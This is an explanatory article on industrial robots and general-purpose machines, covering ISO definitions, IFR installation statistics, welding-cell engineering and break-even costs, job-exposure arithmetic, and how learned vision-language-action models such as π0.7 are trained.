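# Industrial robots, general-purpose machines and forecasts of job loss

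## What is an industrial robot, and what would make a machine general-purpose?

An industrial robot is a motorised, computer-controlled arm that welds, paints, assembles, packs or moves things in a factory. About five million are in use worldwide, and most repeat motions that an engineer set up for one job. A general-purpose machine would do many unrelated tasks, manual or mental, without an engineer reworking it for each one. No machine fully fits that description, though some come much closer than others. The closest are AI systems without robotic arms.

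Forecasts of job loss depend on which kind of machine the forecaster has in mind. Someone who expects more factory arms will predict losses in welding and assembly, while someone who expects a machine that can learn almost any task will predict them in nearly every occupation.

### The definition, clause by clause

The standard definition of an industrial robot comes from the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), which defines it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The robot must be programmable in at least three axes and used for automation in an industrial environment, and it may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that compiles the world's robot statistics, uses the same wording in its guide, *Industrial robots*.

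"Automatically controlled" means that a controller moves the arm, not a person with a joystick. ISO classes a manipulator that someone steers from a distance as a "robotic device", a mechanism that uses robot technology but lacks some characteristic of a robot. The "manipulator" is the arm, a chain of segments that turn or slide against one another, and the motors that drive them. It does not include the gripper, welding gun or spray gun at the tip, which ISO calls the end-effector. An axis is a direction of motion, straight or rotary. Three axes are enough to bring a tool to any point within a block of space, and arms that must also tilt the tool freely usually have six. The clause about industrial environments concerns how the arm is used, so the same arm is an industrial robot when it assembles gearboxes and a service robot when it serves food.

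Two adjectives in the definition, "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose", cause most of the confusion. IFR's *World Robotics 2017 Industrial Robots* (2017) explains both as the previous edition of the standard used them. "Reprogrammable" means that someone can change the programmed motions without physically altering the machine. "Multipurpose" means that someone can adapt the arm to a different application by physically altering it. An engineer who wants a welding arm to stack boxes takes off the welding gun, bolts on a gripper and writes a new program. An arm can therefore be multipurpose in this sense without any ability to work out a new job for itself. ISO does require every robot to have some autonomy, but it defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" from sensing and current state without human intervention, and a person still decides what those tasks are.

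A robot arm can't do anything useful by itself. ISO uses the term "industrial robot system" for the arm together with its end-effector, the sensors and equipment required for the task, and the task program. In a factory, this system is usually inside a work cell, a fenced or fixed station with fixtures to hold the parts, feeders to deliver them and safety equipment to protect people. Integration is the engineering that turns an arm into a working cell for one job.

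Industrial robots are flexible by the standards of factory machinery. IEEE's *Industrial robots*, an overview from the professional association of electrical engineers, counts a machine as a robot only if it can be reprogrammed, which excludes single-purpose transfer machines that move parts from one station to the next. IFR likewise leaves dedicated machine-tool loaders, dedicated circuit-board assemblers and automated storage systems out of its statistics. Japan included dedicated machines in its returns up to 2000, so its early totals are not comparable with those of other countries.

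### How many robots there are

The number of industrial robots working in factories worldwide reached 5 million in 2025, according to IFR's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is 9% more than a year earlier and over twice the number of seven years ago. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots during the year, 11% more than the year before. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59% of the world total, about nine times as many as the United States, which came second. IFR expects annual installations to keep rising to 2029.

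Big countries tend to have more robots in total, so IFR also publishes robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In November 2026 IFR gave a world average of 152, with South Korea highest at 1,066 and Singapore second at 873. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, a Spanish trade press report, also gives figures for Japan, the United States and China.

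| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | 469 |
| World | more than 600,000 | 152 |

South Korea has roughly one robot for every nine manufacturing workers, compared with one for every 66 worldwide. China buys more robots than all other countries together but ranks 19th in robots per manufacturing worker because its manufacturing workforce is very large.

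Robots are concentrated by industry as well as by country. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electrical and electronics firms in China installed 96,400 robots, the automotive industry 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together about 72% of the Chinese total.

The stock figure is an estimate based on sales. In its 2017 edition, IFR said it added up the sales of the past twelve years, assuming that every robot is taken out of service after exactly twelve years, except in countries such as Japan that make their own calculations. A pilot study in 2000 had suggested a working life closer to 15 years, so IFR treated its stock figure as a minimum.

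None of these numbers include mobile warehouse machines. IFR counts them as professional service robots, a separate category for machines that do useful work for people or equipment outside industrial automation. Its latest announcement, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), puts sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of these, ahead of hospitality robots and cleaning robots. The figures cover one year's sales by a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so they can't be added to the stock of five million. Suppliers also sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots that year, mostly household machines, so the number of robots alone is a poor guide to how much human work they do.

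Most service robots are also specialized. IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) describes a market of many niche products and a few uses that sell in large numbers. So neither official category, industrial or service, identifies the machines that would count as general-purpose, and a different test is needed.

### Three questions about generality

Generality is a matter of degree. A machine is more general-purpose when it can do more unrelated tasks, can do them in more varied surroundings, and needs less new engineering for each further task.

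How much engineering each new task requires is probably the most important question for jobs, and the easiest to overlook. Robot arms of a single model may weld in one plant, paint in another and stack boxes in a third, but somebody paid an engineer to set them up for each task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new task takes 400 hours of engineering on one machine and four hours of instruction on another, and that the task occupies a worker for one hour a week. The first machine would take about eight years to save as many hours as its set-up took, while the second would take four weeks. Either machine might be worth having for a weld repeated a thousand times a day, but a good deal of human work consists of occasional tasks, which only a machine that needs little engineering for each new task can take over.

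The table places five machines against the three questions. There is no agreed unit for any of the columns, so the placings are judgements.

| Machine | Unrelated tasks | Surroundings | Engineering for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | One at a time | A fixed station where parts arrive in known positions | A new program, often with a new tool and new fixtures |
| Warehouse vehicle | One: moving goods | Indoor floors shared with people and obstacles | Little for a new route; a different machine for most other work |
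| Driverless car | One: driving | Public roads, with changing traffic and weather | Preparation and testing for a new area; a different machine for other work |
| Humanoid running a learned model | Several, and in principle many | Mostly pilot sites so far | New training examples, and sometimes new hardware |
| AI agent on a computer | Very many | Any software it has access to, but nothing physical | Often only a written instruction |

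A machine can work in varied settings and still do only one task. A driverless car has to cope with roadworks, rain and children on bicycles, a far less controlled setting than any work cell, but it cannot lift a suitcase into its own boot. A warehouse vehicle also does one task, in a simpler setting. IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom*, on sales in 2024, names indoor transport away from public traffic as the most important use in the logistics class.

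The important part of the humanoid is its learned model, a neural network trained on examples to choose movements based on what the cameras show. Engineers can extend it to new tasks by supplying more examples, whereas a welding arm would need someone to program its motions. The robot is more general the fewer examples it needs for a new task and the more reliably it then performs that task.

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step work on a computer with little supervision, such as reading a batch of invoices, correcting a spreadsheet and writing to the suppliers. It is not a robot under ISO's vocabulary, which defines a robot as a mechanism that moves. It is still the most general of the five machines, although it can only do work on a computer. A firm may still have to do some engineering to connect it to accounts and databases, and arrange for someone to check its output.

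Ordinary factory robots can also become more general-purpose without learning anything, when the engineering for each job gets cheaper. IFR notes that suppliers increasingly sell flexible work cells in standard configurations, which fit quickly into an existing production line and make small production runs worth automating.

### Why a human shape does not make a machine general

A sensible argument for building robots in human form is that stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools suit a human body. A robot with a similar build could use them without changes to the room, which would let it work in more places and save some of the engineering.

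Within the physical limits of a robot's body, its control system determines which tasks it can do. A humanoid that replays one recorded sequence is no more general-purpose than a welding arm. A robot with two arms, a wheeled base and a good learned model could be much more general-purpose than a humanoid with a poor model.

Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) in 2025. According to the IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz, most current applications "remain specialized and often require human teleoperation". When a person controls the robot remotely, the robot's generality comes from that person, who is still paid to do the work.

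In *Foreword*, the introduction to IFR's service robot report, Kraus, Graf and Bregler (2025) write that the market used to centre on machines that did a single task well at low cost. They now see massive investment in "multipurpose robots", mostly humanoids, but very limited sales. By "multipurpose" they mean something close to general-purpose, whereas in the ISO sense every welding arm is multipurpose. They leave open whether humanoids will change the industry, but they expect other robots to benefit from the advances in perception and manipulation that humanoid developers are paying for. If they are right, some robots that aren't humanoid will also become more general-purpose.

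### Tasks, occupations and job loss

Machines take over tasks, but forecasters usually count jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as packing a box, and an occupation is a job made up of many tasks. In labour economics, exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a given technology could do or help with. High exposure is not a prediction that the occupation will disappear.

An imaginary warehouse packer spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks: fetching goods from the shelves, packing them, carrying the boxes to the loading bay, updating the stock records, and sorting out damaged or missing orders. A warehouse vehicle can do the carrying, so the packer's exposure to it is one task in five, or 20%. The packer loses eight hours of work a week but still has the other four tasks to do.

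Now suppose the warehouse employs twenty such packers. The vehicles free 160 hours a week, the equivalent of four full-time jobs. Exposure is 20% whether the manager dismisses four packers and shares the remaining tasks among the other sixteen or, if customers want more boxes, keeps all twenty and ships a quarter more.

Gross job loss counts the jobs removed, and net job loss subtracts the jobs created elsewhere. If a manager dismisses four packers, while a delivery firm hires two drivers and a vehicle supplier hires a technician, the gross loss is four and the net loss is one. The new jobs may go to different people in different towns, so even a small net loss can involve a good deal of disruption.

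The exposure figure also depends on which machines the forecaster has in mind. For the same packing job, exposure rises from 20% to 40% if the forecaster includes an AI agent that can update the stock records, and to 80% if they also include a robot that can fetch and pack goods of any shape.

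## How does a factory robot do its job, and what limits it?

Suppose a car-parts plant has to join two pressed steel panels into a door with twelve spot welds. A welding gun squeezes the panels between two copper electrodes and passes a strong current through them, which melts and fuses the metal where the panels touch. A worker holding the gun can see where each weld should go and adjust if a panel is slightly crooked. A typical robot moves the gun to twelve positions that an engineer has stored in its controller, so the welds are good only if the panels are where they were when the engineer stored those positions. Much of the cost of using a robot comes from keeping the panels in the right place.

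### Building the cell

The plant can buy the arm from its manufacturer and install it itself, or hire a system integrator, a firm that combines robots with other equipment into a finished installation. *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's statistical yearbook, describes both routes (Müller, 2025). Integrators sell standard cells for common jobs such as welding and design custom ones for the rest. Because the integrator's work takes time, an arm may go into service the year after it leaves the manufacturer.

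For the door, the integrator bolts the arm to the floor, mounts the welding gun on its wrist and runs power, cooling water and signal cables along the arm. A fence surrounds the station, and opening its gate stops the robot. The fixture inside is a steel frame with pins that fit into holes in the panels and clamps that press the panels against fixed stops. Two pins are enough to fix a flat panel's position and orientation. Sensors in the frame detect whether both panels are present and whether the clamps have closed.

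A robot that loads a lathe needs much the same setup. A tray or conveyor presents each metal blank in a known position, a gripper replaces the welding gun, and a cable carries the signals that open and close the lathe's door.

### Teaching the positions

The arm now needs a task program, the instructions for its movements and for what the tool does along the way. Engineers traditionally write one with a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit with a screen and buttons. The engineer steers the arm until the electrodes sit on either side of the first weld, stores the position, and goes on to the next. The engineer also stores positions between the welds to take the gun round the clamps. Each movement needs a speed and an instruction either to stop exactly at the stored position or to pass close by it without slowing down.

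An engineer can program some arms by taking hold of the wrist and guiding it through the job. Müller notes that this method, together with the ready-made programs that some manufacturers put online, can make an integrator unnecessary for simple tasks in simple surroundings.

The cell produces nothing while the real arm is being taught. Engineers therefore often write the program offline, in a three-dimensional simulation of the cell, and check that the arm can reach every weld without hitting anything. The real cell never quite matches the model. The fixture, for example, may stand a few millimetres from where the drawing puts it, so the program may need correcting on the real arm. A caption in the photo library of IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) mentions the pendant both for programming and for this "touch up" of programs made offline.

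Language models can now write some of this code, but it still needs to be tested. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) combines a language model with a robot simulator because a generated program may follow the requested task and still fail in the configured cell.

### From positions to joint angles

When an engineer teaches a weld with the pendant, the controller can store the joint angles directly. Positions from a drawing or a camera come only as coordinates, as do the points along a straight line between two welds. For these, the controller has to work out which joint angles would put the tool at each point, a calculation known as inverse kinematics.

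An arm with two joints on a flat surface shows how it works. Let the upper arm have length a and the forearm length b, and put the shoulder at the origin. If the shoulder turns by θ₁ and the elbow bends by θ₂, the tip is at

x = a cos θ₁ + b cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = a sin θ₁ + b sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Going the other way, from x and y to the angles, gives

cos θ₂ = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / 2ab

θ₁ = (direction of the target) − (angle between the upper arm and the line from shoulder to tip)

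If both links are 1 metre long and the target is 1 metre to the right and 1 metre up, then cos θ₂ = (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so the elbow bends by 90°. The direction to the target is 45° and the angle to subtract is also 45°, so the shoulder angle is 0°. The upper arm points right and the forearm points straight up. The arm can also reach the target with the upper arm pointing up and the forearm pointing right. The controller normally chooses the pose closer to the arm's current one, unless an obstacle or the range of a joint rules it out. The arm can't reach a target more than 2 metres away, and for such a target the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which no angle has.

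A six-axis arm has to match the tilt of the tool as well as its position, so the equations are longer and there can be more solutions. Modern controllers solve them many times a second. If the target in the example moves 10 mm to the right, the elbow angle changes from 90° to about 89.4° and the shoulder hardly turns. Reaching a displaced part is therefore easy once the controller has the new coordinates, but a basic cell cannot measure them.

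### Running the job

During production, a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that coordinates the line, closes the clamps and checks the fixture's sensors. If both panels are in place, it sends a start signal and the robot moves to the first weld. The robot controller divides the path into short steps, calculates the joint angles for each, and compares them with the measured angles so that the motors can correct any error. At the weld, it signals the welding equipment, waits for a reply that the weld is complete, and moves the arm to the next one. After the twelfth weld, the robot withdraws its arm and signals that it is clear, and the PLC opens the clamps. If an expected signal doesn't arrive, the cell stops until a technician finds out why.

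Manufacturers' data sheets show how well the arms do the mechanical part of this. The table's figures for the larger arm come from *R-2000 Series*, a product page from the Japanese manufacturer FANUC, which recommends the arm for spot welding in car plants. The smaller arm is made by KUKA, and its figures come from *KR 16 R1610-2*, a data sheet published by CSIR, South Africa's national research council.

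| | FANUC spot-welding arm | KUKA KR 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum payload | 210 kg | 20 kg (rated for 16 kg) |
| Reach | 2.66 m | 1.61 m |
| Repeatability | ±0.05 mm | ±0.04 mm |
| Top speed of the base joint | 120° a second | 200° a second |
| Weight of the arm | 1,090 kg | about 255 kg |

Repeatability measures how closely an arm returns to the same position when it repeats a movement. An error of 0.05 mm at the FANUC arm's full reach corresponds to a turn of about a thousandth of a degree at the base. Accuracy measures how close the arm comes to a coordinate it has never visited. It is usually worse than repeatability, which is another reason why engineers touch up simulated programs on the real arm.

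At full reach, rotation at 120° a second would move the FANUC arm's tip at about 5.6 metres a second. But welds on a door are often only centimetres apart, and FANUC's *R-2000iC* brochure states that an axis may not reach its top speed over short distances. Following a line is also harder than returning to a point. For a comparable arm, ABB's *IRB 6710 Family* gives a position repeatability as low as 0.03 mm but a path repeatability of 0.08 to 0.09 mm. Path repeatability matters more for a continuous bead of sealant than for separate spot welds.

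### When a part is moved, bent or unfamiliar

If a panel lies 10 mm to the left of its usual place, every weld lands 10 mm too far to the right on the panel, and some may miss the overlap between the two sheets. High repeatability doesn't help, because the arm returns precisely to its usual position even though the panel has moved.

A bent panel may fit over the pins and trip the sensors but leave a gap between the sheets at one of the welds. The welding gun may squeeze the gap shut, or it may make a weak weld that nobody notices until inspection. The robot has no program for an unfamiliar part, such as the door of a different car, so someone has to write one and probably build another fixture too. *A Robot's Machine Vision is the Key to its Future*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, calls a robot without a vision system "blind" and notes that such a robot's program must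 include a physical definition of the product.

Machine vision is best at correcting for a part that has moved. A camera photographs the panel, and software locates a few features, such as holes, and compares them with a reference image to calculate how far the panel has shifted and rotated. The controller applies this correction to all twelve stored positions before it calculates the joint angles. Even a 2° rotation moves a weld half a metre from the pivot by 17 mm.

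The same correction fails on a bent panel, because a bend moves some welds and leaves others where they were. The plant would need a sensor that measures the surface near each weld, and software that adjusts each position separately. Poor lighting and reflections from oily metal can also spoil the measurement. But where products vary only within a known range, a camera can replace much of the fixturing. A photo in IFR's library shows a packing line where a vision system guides fast robots as they pick up egg tarts of various sizes.

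Force sensing helps with the last millimetre or so. A robot fitting a pin into a hole can press lightly, move the pin in a small spiral until the resistance drops, and then push it in. A robot making the same movement without a force sensor might jam or break the pin. But the sensor gives no information until the pin touches something, so the robot still needs to start close to the hole.

FANUC offers its R-2000iC family of arms with optional force sensing, "bin picking" (taking loose parts out of a box) and visual tracking of parts on a moving line. Each option relaxes one requirement of the cell, but an engineer has to install it, calibrate it and decide what the robot should do when a measurement looks wrong.

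### Collaborative robots

Collaborative robots, or cobots, limit the force and power of their movements so that they can work near people. A plant may be able to run a cobot without a safety fence, but only if the whole application, including the tool, is safe, so a cobot that carries a sharp blade still needs a guard.

People and cobots can then divide a job. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a station for electronic devices, where the cobot drives tiny screws and the worker checks the chips and routes the ribbon cables. Driving the screws is tedious for a person, and routing the cables would be very difficult for the robot. The station is cheaper to engineer because the cobot doesn't have to do the whole job.

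Cobots are also easier to reprogram. Many have interfaces that let a non-specialist give them a new simple task in minutes, according to ABI Research's *Universal Robots Struggles to Find System Integrators to Support Growth*, an analysis of the leading cobot maker. This makes them suitable for small firms. IFR's photo library, for example, includes a two-person family welding business that uses one to keep up with orders. IFR's *Editorial* (2025) describes cobots as a way for such firms to gain experience before they automate anything more complicated.

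Buyers of cobots mainly give up payload. Universal Robots' UR5 carries 5 kg, against 210 kg for the FANUC welding arm, so it could not lift a heavy spot-welding gun. Being safe to touch does not improve a robot's perception, so a cobot without a camera will reach for a moved part in its old place, just as a fenced robot would.

Companies in North America ordered 2,774 cobots in the first half of 2026, or 15.4% of all the robots they ordered. The share was higher in electronics, at 36.5%, and in healthcare, at 43.7%. These figures come from data collected by the trade body A3 and appear in The Robot Report's *Q2 2026 robotics demand increased across industries, reports A3* (2026).

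### How many robots use vision or learned control?

There is no good figure for the share of installed robots that use cameras, or for the share whose movements come from a learned model. The IFR classifies installations by mechanical type, country, industry and application. Its class for packaging robots, for instance, includes both an arm that finds boxes with a camera and an arm without a camera that takes them from a fixed stop. Integrators often add cameras later, so even the manufacturer may have no record of them.

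ABI Research's *Installed Base of Machine Vision Systems in Industrial Manufacturing* forecast 94 million vision systems in factories by 2025, 11% of them using deep learning, in which a neural network learns from example images. That would be nearly twenty vision systems for every industrial robot in the world. Many of them read barcodes or inspect products and have no connection to a robot arm, so the 11% doesn't measure the share of robots that use deep learning. The share of robots that are cobots doesn't measure this either, because "cobot" describes a safety feature. Even a robot that uses a neural network may use it only to find a part, then follow an ordinary program to pick it up.

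### What the arm costs, and what the rest costs

A rough world average for the price of an arm follows from two IFR figures. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) put the market value of industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion. It appeared in January 2026, when IFR's latest annual data were for 2024, and Müller counts 542,076 installations in that year. Assuming that the value also refers to 2024,

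$16.7 billion / 542,076 ≈ $30,800 per robot

The true average could be a few thousand dollars higher or lower, because IFR extrapolates to the world from prices it works out for China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea, which together installed 80% of the robots. The average also includes both small table-top arms and machines that weigh over a tonne.

North American buyers pay about twice as much. A3's figures for the first half of 2026 show $1.166 billion for 17,995 robots, an average of about $64,800 each. Cobots averaged about $41,100. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in the mix of robots and to lower prices in China, where factories installed more than half of the 2024 total.

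Integration usually costs more than the arm. IFR's *What's Next in Automation* (2026) puts annual turnover for complete robot systems, including software and peripherals, at $50 billion, three times the value of the arms alone. That is about $92,000 per robot, including about $61,000 for everything except the arm. The factor of three looks like an industry rule of thumb and may not be a new measurement, since The Robot Report used the same multiple in an earlier market estimate.

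Estimates for particular systems fall on both sides of that average. *Models Matter* (2026) estimates a total system cost of about $60,000 for a laboratory arm that cost $30,000 in 2022 with its gripper and controller. That set-up had no vision system, custom tooling or cell integration, so it is close to a minimum. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) put the cost of a robotic spot welder at $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014, and expected it to fall to $103,000 by 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots replacing human factory workers at faster pace* (2015). The last figure is a forecast from ten years earlier, but it suggests $100,000 is a reasonable round number for a welding cell.

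### How many parts make a robot worthwhile?

Let F be the fixed cost of setting up the job, h the human cost per part and v the robot's running cost per part. Making Q parts by hand costs hQ, and making them with the robot costs F + vQ. The two are equal at the break-even volume

Q* = F / (h − v)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that F is $100,000 and that either a worker or a robot can weld 60 doors an hour. A worker who costs $30 an hour then costs $0.50 per door. If the robot draws an average of 3 kW, as the FANUC arm does, its electricity costs $0.60 an hour at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or one cent per door. Maintenance, new electrodes and some of a technician's time add nine cents per door, so v is $0.10.

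Q* = $100,000 / ($0.50 − $0.10) = 250,000 doors

| | 1,000,000 doors | 5,000 doors |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| Robot: set-up | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Robot: running cost | $100,000 | $500 |
| Robot: total | $200,000 | $100,500 |
| Robot: cost per door | $0.20 | $20.10 |

The robot does the same work on each door, but it saves $300,000 on the long run and loses $98,000 on the short run of 5,000 doors. The set-up would pay off on the short run only if it cost less than $2,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, $2,000 would cover 20 hours of an engineer's time, with nothing left for new equipment.

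A plant that already owns a suitable cell doesn't have to pay for the arm again. If a new fixture and program cost $10,000, the break-even volume drops to 25,000 doors, which is still five times the short run of 5,000. *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026) says that set-up should take significantly less time than doing the job by hand, even for small batches. Doing 5,000 doors by hand takes about 83 hours.

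Wages matter as much as volume. If a worker cost $6 an hour, h would be $0.10, the same as v, and the robot would never pay for itself. BCG said in 2015 that many factory tasks remained manual because labour was cheaper than owning, operating and maintaining a robot system. The number of shifts also matters, since welding 250,000 doors takes about two years on a single shift but about eight months if the cell runs round the clock on weekdays.

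Firms may also want to do better than break even. According to Robohub's *Takeoff in robotics will power the next productivity surge in manufacturing*, BCG expected manufacturers to step up investment once a robot system cost 15% less than a worker. In the example, requiring that saving raises the necessary volume from 250,000 doors to about 308,000. BCG judged that spot welding in American car plants had already passed the threshold, at around $8 an hour for a robot against $25 for a worker. The $8 includes the cost of owning the robot, so using it as v in the formula would count the set-up cost twice.

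### Why robots cluster in car and electronics plants

Car plants build enough cars to recover the cost of the robots. In the example, a plant that builds 200,000 cars a year would break even after 15 months, and a model usually stays in production for several years. The panels are also stiff, come out of the same presses and fit the same pins. A heavy welding gun is hard on a worker's back, so a plant may prefer a robot even where the saving in wages is small.

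Electronics products may change every year, but the popular ones sell in the millions. Suppliers can deliver the components in trays that hold each one in a known position. Some of the industry's robots work in clean rooms, where people would bring in dust. IFR's statistics include the arms that carry silicon wafers there if they have their own control system.

In 2024 the electrical and electronics industry installed 128,899 robots, 24% of the world total, and the automotive industry installed 126,088, or 23%. Metal and machinery firms installed another 16%. IFR does not know the customer's industry for 14% of installations. Electronics and cars account for more than half of the rest. The two industries were "head-to-head" in preliminary figures for 2025, according to IFR's presentation. The car industry is still well ahead in the United States, with 13,500 of the 38,000 robots in the preliminary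 count from IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

Food manufacturers also produce in enormous volumes, yet they accounted for only 4% of the world total in 2024, so volume alone is evidently not enough. Fish fillets differ in size and shape and bend when a gripper lifts them, so a cell needs vision and special tooling, which raise F. Lower wages in some food plants also reduce h.

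The concentration is easing in North America. Orders from food and consumer goods companies rose 17% in the first half of 2026, while orders from carmakers fell 25%. But orders from makers of car components grew, so the change is partly a shift within the car industry. Xinhua reported that in China the car industry's installations grew 38% in 2025, more than twice as fast as those in electronics.

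For small firms, finding someone to do the engineering can be as hard as paying for it. Müller writes that the range of skills needed, including vision and process design, often prevents them from adopting robots, and that integrators are "quite often the bottleneck". ABI Research found that the same shortage was holding back Universal Robots, even though its cobots are among the easiest to program. More advanced control software may not help much by itself. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on learned control, lists high system cost and a lack of common integration standards among the obstacles to using it in factories. IFR reports, however, that easier programming and integration are reducing the cost of deployment. In the welding example, each $1,000 cut from the set-up cost lowers the break-even volume by 2,500 doors.

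## How do robots that learn many tasks differ from programmed ones?

The welding robot moves to twelve positions that an engineer stored in its controller. A robot with a learned model uses a neural network to calculate each movement from the latest camera images rather than following stored positions, so it can adjust if a panel lies 10 mm to the left. To give such a robot a new job, engineers mostly collect examples instead of writing a program.

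A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on data from many tasks, and often from many robots, that developers can adapt to control a particular robot. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A well-documented example is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026.

### From camera images to movement

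Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to peel vegetables. In *π0.7*, the technical paper on the model of the same name, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a loop that most of their robots repeat two or three times a second.

The network receives the latest images from cameras at the front, on each wrist and, on mobile robots, at the rear. It can also receive several earlier images from each camera, taken a second apart, which help with tasks such as putting three mugs under a coffee machine in turn. Sensors supply the joint positions. The text input gives the overall task and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler".

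The network uses these inputs to calculate an action chunk, a sequence of 50 commands for the arms and grippers. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of the commands before the network starts calculating a new chunk from new images. This takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, during which the robot keeps following the old chunk. If the peeler rolls away, the robot can adjust its movements in little more than half a second.

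A conventional feedback controller drives each joint towards its commanded position. If the network outputs gripper positions instead of joint angles, the software first converts them to joint angles by inverse kinematics, as a welding robot's controller does. The learned model replaces the stored positions and the logic of the task program, but the motors are controlled much as they are in a programmed robot.

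On long tasks, a separate network with the same design can choose the next step and write it out as text. An image generator can also produce "subgoal images", pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture can specify details that the text leaves out, such as how the gripper should hold a fridge handle. π0.7 runs on one H100, a data-centre processor, but the image generator needs four more and takes 1.25 seconds to produce each set of pictures.

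### Inside the network

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. About 4 billion of them form the backbone, which started out as Gemma 3, a vision-language model that Google had already trained on images and text. The backbone therefore linked the word "peeler" with the look of a peeler before it received any robot data. The remaining 860 million parameters form the "action expert", a smaller network that takes the backbone's internal results and produces the action chunk.

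The action expert uses a method called flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement in a few steps. This is useful when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. If a mug stood between a gripper and its target, and half of the human demonstrators steered 10 cm to the left of it and half 10 cm to the right, a network trained to output the average would steer straight into the mug.

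In the usual form of flow matching, the training software takes a demonstrated movement a and a random sequence of numbers ε, and mixes them:

x = (1 − s)ε + sa

Here s runs from 0, where x is pure noise, to 1, where x is the demonstrated movement. The network receives x and s along with the images and instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot runs, the action expert starts with fresh noise and repeatedly moves it a short way in the predicted direction. π0.7 takes five steps for each chunk. In the mug example, some random starts lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand route, but very few to the middle.

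*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that flow matching needs fewer calculations than diffusion, a related method that also works by removing noise. This matters when a robot has to produce new movements several times a second.

### What the training maximises

Training adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a high probability to the movements in its examples. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

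maximise E[log π_θ(a_t:t+H | o_t−T:t, C_t)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The network's parameters, which training adjusts |
| π_θ | The policy: the probability that the network gives to a movement, given its inputs |
| t | The present time step |
| a_t:t+H | The actions from now until H steps ahead; in π0.7, a chunk of 50 commands |
| o_t−T:t | The observations from T steps ago until now: camera images and joint positions |
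| C_t | The context: the instruction and any labels or subgoal images |
| E | The average over all the examples in the training data |

The vertical bar means "given". For each moment in each example, the expression measures how probable the recorded movement was under the network, given what the cameras and sensors had just recorded and what the robot was supposed to do. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities over many examples into a sum, which is easier to maximise. Flow matching doesn't calculate this probability exactly, so the training improves an approximate lower bound on it.

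The formula has no term for success, and the network learns to imitate whatever is in the data. Physical Intelligence still trains it on bad examples, which the context C_t makes possible.

### Learning from poor examples

Human demonstrations are the most direct training data. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. These recordings are slow to make, so Ai and colleagues add data that is easier to collect. They use recordings of robots running earlier models, including failed attempts and moments when a person stepped in to correct the robot. They also use public robot datasets, first-person videos of people doing tasks, and images and text from the web.

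Each recording of a robot attempt can have labels for its length, its overall quality from 1 to 5, and any segments that contain a mistake. A full prompt for the peeling task might specify a speed of 8,000 time steps (160 seconds at 50 steps a second), a quality of 5, and no mistakes.

Suppose the data contain 100 attempts to pick up a mug (the numbers here are invented). In 40 the gripper takes the handle cleanly, and in 60 it knocks the mug over. A network that imitates all 100 without quality labels would tend to knock the mug over. With labels, it learns one pattern of movement for "quality 5" and another for "quality 2", and the operator always asks for 5. The poor attempts can still be useful because they show how the arm moves, what mugs look like from many angles, and what the scene looks like after a slip. For speed, the operator asks for a shorter time than about 85% of the recorded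 attempts took.

Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though the data's average quality fell. Without labels, adding the poorer data could make the model worse. This test is fairly direct but covers only one kind of task. In a wider comparison that also included making espresso and assembling boxes, removing either the labels or the robots' own attempts reduced performance on every task.

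Web data help in a different way. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which covers an earlier model, describes a test in which the robot had to move named objects into a drawer, including kinds of object absent from the robot data. The robot succeeded 94% of the time with web data and 74% without. Removing the web data made almost no difference on cleaning tasks with more familiar objects. Images and captions from the web contain no motor commands, but they can evidently help a robot recognise an unfamiliar object.

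Videos of people show much more physical work than recordings of robots do, but they don't show which commands would make a robot do the same work. Developers are collecting them on a huge scale anyway. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video, or about 170 years of waking life.

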